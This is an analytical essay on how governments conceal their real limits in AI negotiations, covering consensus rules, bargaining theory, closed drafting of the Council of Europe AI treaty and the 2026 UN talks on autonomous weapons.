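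Sometimes a government has no position because its ministries are still arguing. When a committee of the Council of Europe first discussed a draft AI treaty in September 2022, the EU had not yet authorised anyone to negotiate. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) records that the European Commission and EU member states could ask questions but could not take an official position on the draft. EU states made up 27 of the organisation's 46 members. The EU said at the same meeting that it strongly supported the work, though its members' silence on the draft could have been mistaken for reluctance.

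Under a consensus rule, a government can also stay silent and let another government object. Suppose several governments secretly oppose a text, and one objection is enough to block it. Adoption would do each of them 4 units of harm, and objecting in public would do the objector 1 unit. If they can't coordinate, in equilibrium each objects just often enough to leave the others indifferent between objecting and staying silent. With two secret opponents, an average of 1.5 will object. With ten, the average is 1.4, because each is more likely to leave objecting to the others. The number of public objectors is therefore almost no indication of how many governments oppose the text.

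The vote on the Arms Trade Treaty revealed some of this hidden reluctance. Only three governments had blocked consensus, but 23 abstained in the vote five days later. An abstention is weaker than an objection, and some of the 23 might have let the treaty through if nobody else had blocked it. But most of them had not needed to show their doubts while three others took the blame for blocking it.

A government can also support a rule in public because it expects someone else to block it, and so gain credit without having to follow the rule. This makes China's calls for a global AI framework hard to interpret. While the United States refuses, China doesn't have to reveal which limits on its own laboratories it would accept. Similar doubts apply to smaller states that endorse compulsory testing without promising to pass a law requiring it. They may be sincere, but sincere and insincere supporters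 behave alike until the objecting government gives way or the others proceed without it.

### The people who can reject the deal

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam compared international negotiation to a game played at two tables. A negotiator bargains with foreign governments at one table and deals at the other with the legislators, ministries, companies and voters at home who could reject an agreement or refuse to carry it out. Putnam called the range of agreements these domestic groups would accept the negotiator's win-set. Two governments can reach a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

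Suppose negotiators rate the strictness of a testing standard from 0 to 10. Country A's parliament would accept anything from 4 upwards, and country B's would accept anything up to 6, so any standard between 4 and 6 is possible. If B's parliament lowers its limit to 5, a deal is still possible, and it will be closer to what B's industry wants. If it lowers its limit to 3, there is no deal. A narrow win-set, the range of standards a parliament would accept, is therefore an advantage as long as it still overlaps with the other country's. B's negotiator gains by making her parliament look tougher than it is, as long as she doesn't persuade A to give up.

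The US Senate must approve a treaty by two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can defeat one even when all 100 vote. This gives American negotiators an unusually convenient reason to refuse. A delegate who says that the Senate would never accept compulsory testing may well be right. But presidents can make some international agreements without a Senate vote, and a delegate may have reasons not to mention this. Other governments can at least check the claim about the Senate by counting likely votes, which is easier than finding out what a president privately thinks.

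Putnam's main case was the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy, as its partners had demanded, and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, appeared reluctant in public to the end. Putnam reports that Schmidt's closest advisers suspected he had let himself be pushed into a policy he privately favoured but might not have got through at home without the summit. In each of the main countries, some officials already wanted what foreign governments were asking for, and the outside pressure helped them win the argument.

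This suggests looking for allies inside the country that refuses. Some American AI companies have already signed the Paris Call, although their government has not. If these companies told Congress that they wanted the same duties in law, an American refusal would be easier to reverse. Foreign governments applying pressure would have no one to help if no important domestic group wanted the rule.

A signature can exaggerate what a country will accept, just as a refusal can hide it. Negotiators can promise more than their countries will deliver, which Putnam called involuntary defection because the negotiator may have meant to keep her word. The United States' signing of the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which it has not ratified, may be an example of this.

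A public refusal may itself create a limit, because a leader who has told voters he will never accept global rules may lose their support if he later accepts them. Political scientists call this an audience cost. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. By the same reasoning, voters might forgive a leader for dropping a refusal if the deal looked good. Trump went from expecting no guardrails to announcing joint ones with China in eight weeks, so his audience costs on AI may be smaller than his language suggests.

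### How two cautious governments miss a deal

Hidden limits can cause a deadlock even when both sides would gain from an agreement. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983), by Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson, gives the standard example, which involves a buyer and a seller. The same reasoning applies if a coalition of governments offers a holdout something in return for accepting a duty to report incidents.

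The coalition would gain *v* from the holdout's acceptance, and accepting would cost the holdout *c*. Each side knows only its own number, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely for both. The two sides simultaneously name a figure: the coalition's offer is the most it will pay, and the holdout's demand is the least it will take. If the offer is at least as high as the demand, the coalition pays the midpoint between them. Otherwise, the talks end.

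If both were honest, they would agree whenever *v* exceeded *c*, which happens in half of all cases. But if the holdout is honest, the coalition does better by understating *v*. A coalition that offers *b* can then expect to gain *v* × *b* − ¾ × *b*², which is largest when *b* is two-thirds of *v*. If it values the deal at 0.9, it can expect about 0.20 by offering 0.9 and 0.27 by offering 0.6. With the lower offer, it loses some deals that would have brought it little, but pays less in the rest. The holdout has the same incentive to exaggerate its cost.

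In the standard solution, where each side allows for the other's exaggeration, the coalition offers ⅔*v* + 1/12 and the holdout demands ⅔*c* + ¼. (The formulas matter only when *v* is above ¼ and *c* is below ¾, because a side with no chance of a deal can name any figure.) The offer therefore reaches the demand only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least ¼.

| Coalition's real value (*v*) | Holdout's real cost (*c*) | Offer | Demand | Result |
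|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.45 | Deal at 0.53 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.52 | No deal, though both could have gained |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | No deal, and none was worth making |

The parties agree in 9/32 of all cases, or about 28 per cent, although a worthwhile deal exists in 50 per cent. They therefore miss about 44 per cent of worthwhile deals. The missed deals would have brought an average joint gain of only 0.12, compared with 0.5 for the deals they make, so they still get 84 per cent of the total possible gain.

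A cleverer procedure would not solve the problem. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite considered negotiations in which each side's limit is private and independent of the other's, and neither side can be sure that a worthwhile deal exists. They proved that no procedure can then secure every worthwhile deal unless it forces somebody to take part at an expected loss or brings in outside money. They also found that, with evenly spread limits like these, splitting the difference can do as well on average as any procedure that needs no subsidy.

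An outside sponsor could make it safe for both sides to state their real limits, but this would be expensive. The sponsor would charge the coalition only what the holdout demanded and pay the holdout everything the coalition offered, so neither could improve its own terms by lying. The sponsor would have to cover the difference, which equals the deal's combined value to the two sides. No obvious sponsor exists for an AI safety standard.

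The example is much simpler than a real negotiation, in which governments bargain over many subjects at once, talk before they make offers, and can return with another proposal. The game also has other solutions, including one in which neither side makes a serious offer because it expects none from the other. Still, the example shows that a failed round is weak evidence that no deal was possible, especially if the likely gains were small. If both governments stood to gain a great deal from a standard and still failed to agree round after round, hidden limits alone would be a less convincing explanation.

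Repeated talks may also make governments less candid, although people who recommend them usually expect them to reveal what governments want. In the single round described here, anyone who knew the holdout's formula could work back from its demand of 0.52 to its real cost of 0.4, but too late for that to matter. If the coalition could use the answer next year, the holdout would have a reason to disguise its limit more heavily this year.

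### Public words, private words and actions

Many theorists of crisis bargaining expect public statements to be more credible than private ones, because a leader can abandon a private threat quietly but risks audience costs if he abandons a public one. But if governments exaggerate in public, they might be more believable in private.

Katagiri and Min tested this with over 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963. They took private Soviet statements from 3,977 American diplomatic documents, mostly cables, and public ones from 10,715 translated broadcasts and press releases. Another 3,726 documents from the White House showed how American leaders interpreted Soviet behavior. The researchers hand-coded a sample from each collection for signs that the Soviets were willing to use force over Berlin, then trained a statistical model to classify the rest. They also used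 newspaper reports to identify 91 hostile actions, mostly the stopping or detention of military convoys and transports.

They then compared the signals with the number of White House documents each week that expressed concern about Soviet willingness to use force, an average of about 2.5. In their April 2018 draft, they estimate how much one extra signal eventually raised that number, counting only statements by senior officials.

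| One extra signal | Long-run rise in worried White House documents |
|---|---|
| Hostile action | 12 to 15 per cent |
| Private statement | 5 to 8 per cent |
| Public statement | 2 to 3 per cent, too uncertain to distinguish from zero |

Actions mattered most, followed by private statements and then public ones. Katagiri and Min's explanation for why public statements mattered less than private ones is that they have to serve several audiences at once. This makes them less consistent with each other, and officials who receive thousands of them learn to discount them. In the draft, public statements did vary more in hostility than private ones.

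The 1973 Middle East war shows how badly governments can misread each other's public signals. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, declared that he would impose a ceasefire alone if the Americans did not join him. He did not intend to fight and expected the Americans to recognize the threat as rhetoric. The Nixon administration instead put its forces on high alert to show resolve. Many Soviet leaders thought the alert was meant to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal. The two governments cleared up the misunderstanding in private.

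The Berlin study, however, measures what the White House believed, not whether the Soviet statements were true. Private messages might have been both persuasive and misleading. The difference in noise may also come partly from how the material was collected, since American diplomats chose what to put in their cables, while the broadcast service translated public statements in bulk. A signal that arrived in the same week as a worried memo did not necessarily cause it, although the main results largely held when the researchers compared each week's memos with the previous week's signals.

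Applying the results to AI talks raises a more basic problem. A threat to use force is a claim about what a government will do, whereas a real limit is the worst deal it would accept. A delegate talking to the person she is bargaining with has as much reason to exaggerate her limit in private as in public, because she still wants better terms even when she doesn't have to perform for voters.

### Closed doors and confidential chairs

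In *Open-Door or Closed-Door?* (2004), David Stasavage used a formal model to examine how publicity affects negotiators. The public often can't tell whether a representative shares its interests. If it can watch the talks, she has a reason to take an uncompromising position to prove her loyalty, even when she knows a compromise would serve the public better. Closed doors let her compromise without looking disloyal, but they also make it harder to discover whether she is serving a private interest.

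The delegates who wrote the American constitution in Philadelphia in 1787 met in secret. James Madison reportedly said decades later that no constitution would have been adopted if the debates had been open. He was in a good position to judge, but his claim cannot be tested.

Secrecy is a problem in AI talks because companies know far more about their systems than most delegations do. A government could take its industry's wording into a closed session and later describe the result as the best that other governments would accept. Negotiators could instead publish every draft with the reasons for each change, but without naming the governments that asked for it. Outsiders could then criticise the text, and delegates would still not have to defend their concessions in front of the press.

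A trusted chair can also help by learning each government's limit in private. In *The Power of the Chair* (2010), the political scientist Jonas Tallberg compared chairs in the EU, the world trade talks and UN environmental conferences. These chairs often met delegations separately and heard in confidence how far each could go. A chair with this information may find a deal that the parties could not see, because each knew only its own limit. If she sees several possible deals, she may also choose the one her own government likes best. Tallberg found evidence of both effects, though formal rules and the parties' ability to reject a proposal restricted how far chairs could favour their own governments.

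Myerson and Satterthwaite's result applies to chairs too. If a delegate expects the chair to use her answer to choose the terms, she will gain by exaggerating her limit, even if the chair never repeats it. A chair can reduce posturing and stop two governments from missing a deal through ignorance, but can't remove the incentive to exaggerate. Delegates are more likely to be frank with a chair they will meet again, since the chair may later discover that they misled her.

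The co-chairs of the UN's AI dialogue could hear governments in confidence before the session in May 2027. They will have less to work with than Tallberg's chairs, because their task is to find common understandings and they have no treaty text to adjust.

### The closed drafting in Strasbourg

The Council of Europe's AI treaty is the best-documented case of governments excluding outsiders from an AI negotiation. In January 2023, the news site Euractiv reported that the United States had succeeded in having civil society groups excluded from the drafting. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* quotes Euractiv's explanation that Washington wanted "to avoid countries' positions becoming public". If that is true, the American government was trying to hide the gap between countries' stated positions and their real limits.

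The official papers confirm the exclusion but date it to the previous autumn. The Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022), dated 23 September, provides for a drafting group "composed of potential Parties", meaning governments and the EU. The excluded groups could still attend the full committee, to which the drafting group reported. Non-member states such as the United States also sat in the drafting sessions because they could become parties.

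The report on the September session attributes the proposal for a smaller drafting group only to "some Delegations", and nothing in these papers identifies the United States as its source. The evidence for an American role is Euractiv's account, which Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process* and Statewatch both attribute to anonymous sources. CAIDP, an American research group that was among those excluded, also blames non-member states, but it may have relied on Euractiv's account too.

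The committee adopted the list containing its decision on the closed group at the end of its September meeting. This conflicts with the claim by Euractiv's sources that the committee had never formally made that decision and that the secretariat, under American pressure, had written the minutes as if it had. Whatever happened in September, the committee returned to the question in January. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on that session describes a letter in which six organisations asked to join the drafting or at least observe it. Four member states supported closer observation, but the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2023) records that the committee chose not to revise its decision.

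The United States had no vote in the committee. It may have asked for closed drafting, and the secretariat may have wanted to please a government whose signature would make the treaty more important. But the European members could have refused, and some of them may have been glad to negotiate in private and let the Americans take the criticism. The anonymous sources could not show this, and neither can the minutes, because they don't name the delegations on either side.

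The committee's chair, Thomas Schneider of Switzerland, softened the exclusion. The full committee would meet before and after each drafting session, and within days everyone would receive the proposed text with reasons for the changes. Outside groups could then comment and suggest wording. At least for organisations with observer status, this was close to publishing the drafts without showing which government had asked for what.

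The arrangement did not keep the main American position secret for long. Euractiv's *EU’s AI ambitions at risk* (June 2023) reported an American-led push to leave private companies out of the treaty. By January 2024, the push had produced a stalemate. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reported that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain had threatened not to sign if the treaty covered companies. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* reported that Canada, Japan and Britain were supporting Washington in the dispute as the committee approached its final draft.

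All five governments signed the final treaty, which covers companies but lets each state choose how. If the law firm summarised their threat accurately, the threat overstated their real limit, because they accepted a weak version of what they had refused. The other governments settled for this text, so it is unknown whether the five would have accepted a stronger version.

The other side's limit also became apparent. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the treaty did not cover public and private bodies equally. The governments that wanted equal coverage evidently preferred a weaker treaty with American support to a stronger one without it. If they had said so in 2022, the Americans would have had little reason to offer anything.

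It is hard to tell whether closed drafting helped. The drafters missed their target of finishing in 2023 and still ended up in a public standoff. Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* points out that civil society took part in modernising the Council's privacy convention and helped to shape the result. The Council can therefore draft openly. But the AI talks included the United States, which had more companies to protect, so the comparison between the two negotiations is imperfect.

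### Reading a government from outside

Most people who want to judge a refusal will never attend a closed session, so they have to rely on what gets out. Leaked papers are tempting evidence because they were not written for the public. In October 2022, American officials sent a "non-paper", an unofficial document for discussion, to selected EU governments and the European Commission. Euractiv's *The US unofficial position on upcoming EU Artificial Intelligence rules* reports that the officials asked for a narrower definition of AI in the EU's AI Act, a broader exemption for general-purpose systems, and risk assessments tailored to individual cases.

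The paper is good evidence of what the Americans wanted, but it doesn't show what they would have accepted, because even a confidential request is an opening position. A document's timing also affects how much it shows about a government's limit. Statewatch published Britain's early comments on the Council of Europe treaty, which were "initial official-level views" that civil servants wrote while the country was between administrations. Britain did not ask in them for the treaty to cover companies, which fits its later support for the American position, but no new minister had yet approved the comments.

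Domestic law is usually better evidence of a government's real limit than a stated refusal, because it is harder to fake. A government that already makes its own developers test their models would lose little by promising other countries that it will continue. One that only invites developers to cooperate, as the United States does, would have to change its own policy first. But a government may refuse to promise abroad what it already does at home because it wants to remain free to stop.

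Each of these signs is more useful when combined with another that has a different weakness. For instance, if a government softened a clause in closed session and its parliament was debating a similar law, bargaining tactics would be less likely to explain both.

| Sign | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Amendments in closed session | Which parts of a text a government is trying to make acceptable | It may weaken a text that it never intends to join |
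| A recorded vote | Reluctance that governments could hide under consensus | The reason may be unrelated: Ukraine abstained on the UN's AI panel because of a Russian nominee |
| Domestic law | Duties that a government has already accepted for its own companies | A government can repeal its own law more easily than it can leave a treaty, so it may still refuse the same duty abroad |
| A leaked paper | Requests and arguments meant for a small audience | Whoever leaked it chose what to release, and the paper may contain an opening bid or an outdated draft |
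| Silence | Possible willingness to let a text pass | The delegation may have no instructions, or may expect another government to object |
| Signing a weaker text | A deal that the government's leaders preferred to none | They might have accepted more, and their legislature may accept less |

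## What does a consensus rule do to a party that refuses?

The longest-running AI negotiation is about autonomous weapons, which use sensor data to select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or can't be aimed at soldiers alone. The talks have always operated by consensus, so any of the convention's 128 parties can stop a decision by objecting.

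Consensus bodies regularly adopt texts, even when they have many members. If 128 governments each had an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing a text, they would fail to agree 72 per cent of the time. But governments don't decide independently, and members change the text until the last government stops objecting. A refusal therefore tends to affect the wording, and a meeting may end in agreement without achieving what most of its members came to do.

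### Twelve years of mandates

Governments held informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group began work in 2017. By 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile wanted to negotiate a treaty. The United States and Russia thought existing law was enough. China said it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly that few real systems would have qualified.

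In 2019 the parties adopted 11 guiding principles, which created no new duties. The principles affirmed that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them.

The first serious attempt to start treaty negotiations failed at the review conference of December 2021. Kahn (2021), in *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots*, named the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel among the opponents. According to *CCW Review Conference will provide a foundation for negotiations regardless of outcome*, by Article 36, a British group that campaigns for a treaty, objectors at the expert group's last meeting before the conference removed one point of agreement after another until "there was literally nothing left".

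The mandates since then have changed slowly.

| Decision | What the group was to do |
|---|---|
| 2021 | "Consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | Formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, "without prejudging its nature" |
| 2026 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The verb in 2026 was the same as in 2021, but its object had changed from "possible measures," which could have meant almost anything, to an instrument, which is at least a single document. In five years, the majority had moved from discussing ideas to drafting a text of unknown legal force.

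The 2023 mandate proved more useful than campaigners had suggested. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) dismissed it as a long-winded way of saying that the group would continue to gather ideas. But the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, turned the proposals into a single draft, and governments began to say they would negotiate on it. In September 2025, 42 states said so in a joint statement. By August 2026 more than 70 had, including 66 parties to the convention, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Those 66 were just over half the membership, which would have been an important threshold if the body decided by vote.

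### The last day in September

The expert group had 30 days of formal meetings over three years to finish its draft. The December 2025 version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) opens with the condition that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Complicated negotiations often use this rule because it lets a government accept one paragraph provisionally while it waits to see the others. But nobody can rely on an agreed paragraph until the end. By the last day, the governments that wanted a treaty could lose three years of work, so they had much more at stake than a government that doubted the need for one.

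The last day of the talks was Friday 4 September 2026. The Washington Post later reported, citing documents and three people familiar with the talks, that American and Russian diplomats spent about 15 hours reworking the text. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays the Post's account and a separate list of the changes compiled by Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty.

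| Subject | What happened to it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable and reliable operation | Removed | A commander can't judge whether an attack will be lawful without knowing what the weapon will do |
| Human review of military targets that AI identifies | Removed | A person could catch a mistaken target before the attack |
| Ethical considerations | Removed | Some governments object to machines killing people even when the law allows it |
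| Traceability and explainability | Removed | Investigators need to find out why a system chose a target |
| Design and development | Removed | Some faults are easier to prevent before a weapon reaches the battlefield |
| International law in general | Narrowed to humanitarian law | Human rights law also limits the use of force |
| Human control and judgement | Kept, as a requirement for complying with the law | It gives later negotiators a principle to build on |

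There is strong evidence that the deletions were made, but the evidence attributing them to Washington and Moscow comes mainly from anonymous sources and campaigners. The US State Department and Russia's foreign ministry did not respond to the Post. Delegates discussed the result the following week at a preparatory meeting, which has an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Austria complained of important deletions and "partly fundamental changes" that "a few delegations" had brought at the last minute. Brazil and Cuba also listed missing safeguards, but none of the three countries named the delegations responsible.

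Brazil said references to reliability, predictability and traceability had been in all the earlier versions. But Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reports that participants at a consultation in January had already complained that such wording was missing from the draft. It may have been taken out and then restored before September. If so, its removal on the last day ended a longer dispute.

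The United States may have had practical reasons to object to these safeguards. The Post had reported that American forces used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. A rule on human review would have applied to such work. The Pentagon was also rewriting its directive on autonomous weapons, so American delegates may have been reluctant to accept wording that their government might abandon within months.

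The number of lawyers mattered too. Washington and Moscow each had about ten, nearly double the number in many other delegations. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) quotes the Post's remark that changes came so quickly that smaller delegations were "left dizzied". Every party has the same right to object, but a delegate has to understand an amendment before she can decide whether to object, so a veto is more useful to a government that can keep ten lawyers in the room until the end.

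The majority still got the group's first agreement on what a lethal autonomous weapon is. According to the United Nations transcript of the last day, In den Bosch put on record that the description depends on what a system can do, and that the group had not adopted proposals to base it on the system's intended purpose or main function. Under those proposals, a manufacturer could have avoided the rules by saying that it had designed the weapon for something else.

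Some governments qualified their acceptance of the text before the group adopted it. Türkiye said it would join the consensus on the understanding that "must" referred only to each state's existing obligations, and that the references to human control created no new legal standard. It added that the work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. The chair agreed to record this. A text can therefore be weaker than its wording suggests, because a government can let it pass while putting a narrow reading on record.

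### From "protocol" to "instrument"

The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency relaying Reuters. On Monday, Russia blocked the agenda, and diplomats said its procedural objections led to several formal meetings being cancelled.

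*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the wording changed. Løvold edits a newsletter that favours a treaty, and his description of the closed sessions is partly second-hand.

| Time | Wording under discussion | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | A clear majority supported it, and a dozen states wanted to finish in one year |
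| Thursday evening | The main parts in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" | The protocol would mainly clarify or codify existing law |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | New rules only "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" | The presumption that it would be a protocol disappeared |
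| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | No commitment to any binding element |
| About 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | No "negotiate", no "prohibitions and restrictions" |

Løvold writes that nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was. The convention is already a framework with five protocols attached, each on a type of weapon or its remains. The phrase lasted only a few hours. It probably appealed to negotiators because it kept the word "protocol" for one side and sounded less definite to the other.

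A mandate to "negotiate" rather than "elaborate" would have committed governments to seeking an agreement on rules, even though the two words can describe much the same work. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" as well as to "prohibitions and restrictions". The new mandate lasts two years. Governments postponed the question they had come to settle, which was whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. The experts will also make a recommendation on that, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

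The head of the Russian delegation reportedly insisted that he lacked instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Other delegates suspected the kind of two-level game that Putnam described, but they had no way to check. Dozens of governments had been calling for negotiations for more than a year, so Moscow had had plenty of time to send new instructions. If the delegation really had none, Moscow had probably chosen not to send any.

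Under a consensus rule, a delegate's lack of instructions is particularly useful to a government that refuses to move. In a body that votes, a delegate without instructions abstains and the others go ahead. In Geneva, where decisions required consensus, the other delegates had to wait for her, change the text or go home without a mandate.

### Who blocked the mandate?

The press accounts agree on the result but divide the responsibility differently.

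| Account | Russia | United States | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Løvold | Refused "negotiate" in the final hours | Helped weaken the text and got what it wanted | Not named |
| LB.ua, a Ukrainian site relaying The Guardian | Actively obstructed stricter limits | Did not support binding rules | Not named |
| Khaama Press, relaying Reuters | Opposed the proposed approach | Opposed it | Opposed it |
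| The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) | Opposed binding commitments and delayed meetings | Opposed binding commitments | Opposed binding commitments |

These accounts are compatible. Several governments opposed a binding treaty, but Russia seems to have been the one that refused the last few versions of the mandate. Because it kept objecting, nobody found out whether the United States would, at two in the morning, have accepted a mandate with the word "negotiate" in it.

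Probably more governments were reluctant than the three in the headlines. In September, Türkiye had opposed using the group's work as a basis for a treaty, India had asked for a mandate to "continue deliberations", and Britain had called for one that could "command broad support". It is unclear what Britain meant, since under a consensus rule one objection can block a mandate that has broad support. India and Britain were on Kahn's list of opponents in 2021, but the November accounts don't name either. These governments may have softened their positions, or they may have let Russia object for them.

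European governments took different positions at the September meeting. Austria wanted to negotiate a protocol, and Switzerland wanted negotiations aimed at a binding instrument, though it was open to including non-binding parts. Spain asked for "the best possible mandate". France said the mandate could be to negotiate, but offered to work on any version that could get consensus. Germany spoke of work on a "meaningful instrument" and was very pleased with September's text, given how far apart governments had been and how easily the talks could have collapsed.

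China said it supported the development of rules and hoped the conference would reach a "mutually acceptable mandate" through "consensus-based negotiations". Those negotiations would be over the mandate, not necessarily a treaty. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, China had also sided with Israel, Russia and the United States in 2025 on keeping the word "lethal" in the definition, which the four countries noted was in the group's title and mandate. China could therefore support rules in general without having to say which ones it would accept.

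The American position in Geneva also looks odd beside the Shenzhen understanding, which Bessent described to CNBC on the conference's last scheduled day.

### Who pays for a concession

World trade talks also worked by consensus, so the smallest member could formally block a deal. Yet the legal scholar Richard Steinberg found in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) that the results tended to reflect what the United States and the European Community wanted. He argued that the rule gave every government the same right to refuse, but refusing hurt some more than others. A small exporter that blocked a deal could lose access to the largest markets, which could manage without its goods.

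The end of the Uruguay Round in 1994 is his clearest example. Many developing countries disliked parts of the package, especially the rules on intellectual property. The United States and the European Community put the whole package into a new organisation, the World Trade Organization, and withdrew from the old trade agreement. Reluctant countries could still refuse the package, but they would have lost their guaranteed access to the American and European markets.

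In Geneva, the governments that want new rules have no comparable threat. They can't take anything valuable away from Russia or the United States by leaving the talks, so they have to keep softening the text.

Suppose, as a simple model, that the strictness of a rule runs from 0 for no rule to 10 for a complete ban. The majority wants 8, the holdout wants 1, and each dislikes a text more the further it is from what it wants. Having no text means a strictness of 0, which is 1 point from what the holdout wants, so it will accept anything up to 2, which is equally far. The majority prefers even a text at 1 or 2 to no text.

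| Situation | Strictest text the holdout will accept | How far the majority has to move |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus, and refusal costs nothing extra | 2 | 6 points |
| Consensus, and refusal costs the holdout 3 points | 5 | 3 points |
| Majority vote | Its consent isn't needed | None, but the holdout can stay out |

In the first row, the majority gives up 6 points and the holdout at most 1. This result doesn't depend on how many governments are in the majority. That fits what happened in Geneva, where support for negotiations rose from 42 states to about 100 in 14 months, while the proposed mandate became weaker in its final five days. More supporters would help only if they made refusal worse for the holdout.

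The final mandate was also close to what the Americans had described in September. Their delegate said then that the group would almost certainly need several years and more detailed legal and technical work, and spoke of "the elaboration of an instrument". Russia gave up slightly more. It had wanted the expert group to remain "a forum for discussions" and saw no convincing case for new restrictions, yet it accepted work on an instrument with a set date. It risked little by accepting, since it can block the instrument in 2028.

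Russia may have accepted a mandate at all because it wanted to keep the subject in the convention. Its delegate had called the convention "the best possible platform" and said that discussing these weapons elsewhere would be counterproductive. Under the consensus rule, a holdout's veto is valuable only while the other governments stay, and about 100 frustrated governments would have had a good reason to leave if the conference had produced nothing.

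Some of the others had hinted that they might not. Brazil said that merely extending the existing discussions was unacceptable. Panama questioned whether the group was still worth its cost and suggested limiting it to five days of meetings if it had no mandate to negotiate. But South Africa, which also wanted a negotiating mandate, warned that moving the talks elsewhere could deepen divisions. Russia could reasonably conclude that it had to offer something, but not much.

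A party that refuses in Geneva mainly risks its reputation, which the model leaves out. The objector has to speak up while everyone else waits, and newspapers print its name. More bad publicity probably made little difference to Russia, which was already under sanctions for its invasion of Ukraine. The Americans were less exposed to bad publicity because Russia was objecting more loudly.

### The case for keeping everyone in the room

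Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the November result a "significant achievement". She acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, but said the path to one was "still open", a phrase also used by Julien Thoeni, the Swiss president of the conference. Both had reasons to defend their own process, but a diplomat from a country that wanted new law was also somewhat relieved. According to InfoCom, the diplomat told reporters that the result was "disappointing, but it could have been much worse".

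The more serious defence of requiring consensus is that it is better to wait for a modest rule that covers most of the weapons than to write a strict one that covers very few. Singapore's delegate argued in September that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states best able to build and use these weapons did not join. India said the convention was the right forum because it brings the major military powers together with everyone else.

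Whether that is true depends on how much the strict rule would cover. In the example above, the majority could adopt a rule of strictness 8 without the holdouts or share one of strictness 2 with them. Suppose a rule's value is its strictness multiplied by the share of the world's autonomous weapons it covers. The shared rule covers all of them and is worth 2, so the strict rule is better if its members have more than a quarter of the weapons. If the shared rule has only an even chance of becoming binding, and is worthless otherwise, the threshold falls to an eighth.

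Nobody has a reliable count of these weapons, and the United States, Russia, China and Israel probably have a large share of the most capable ones. But the willing group includes at least one country with something to give up. LB.ua reports that Ukraine was among the states that supported or were prepared to accept a protocol, although it is fighting a war in which such technology is increasingly important.

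The calculation also omits any effect a strict treaty might have on countries outside it, which supporters of the landmine route regard as one of its main benefits. It omits a drawback as well, which is the risk that members would leave if their enemies kept the weapons.

Governments have agreed on strong rules by consensus before. In 1995, they used the same convention to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely, and the United States, Russia and China all later joined the ban. But those governments had not come to depend on blinding lasers. In the current talks, innovation, military advantage and great-power status seem to come first, as Creutz (2026) finds in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*.

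Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) gives a different reason to continue, arguing that people who treat anything short of a ban as failure may overlook how much governments already agree on. There is some support for this in September's talks, where even the Americans said that a shared description of the weapons had "long eluded" the group. An agreed description will be useful in any later treaty, including one the United States refuses to join.

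Human Rights Watch (2022) doubts that patience will be enough. It blames the convention's poor record on the parties' lack of a common purpose, their use of consensus, the absence of deadlines, and the risk that outsiders will lose access. The November decision improves only the lack of deadlines, by setting one for 2028. That may not help much, since a holdout that is content with the current law loses nothing when a deadline passes. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol.

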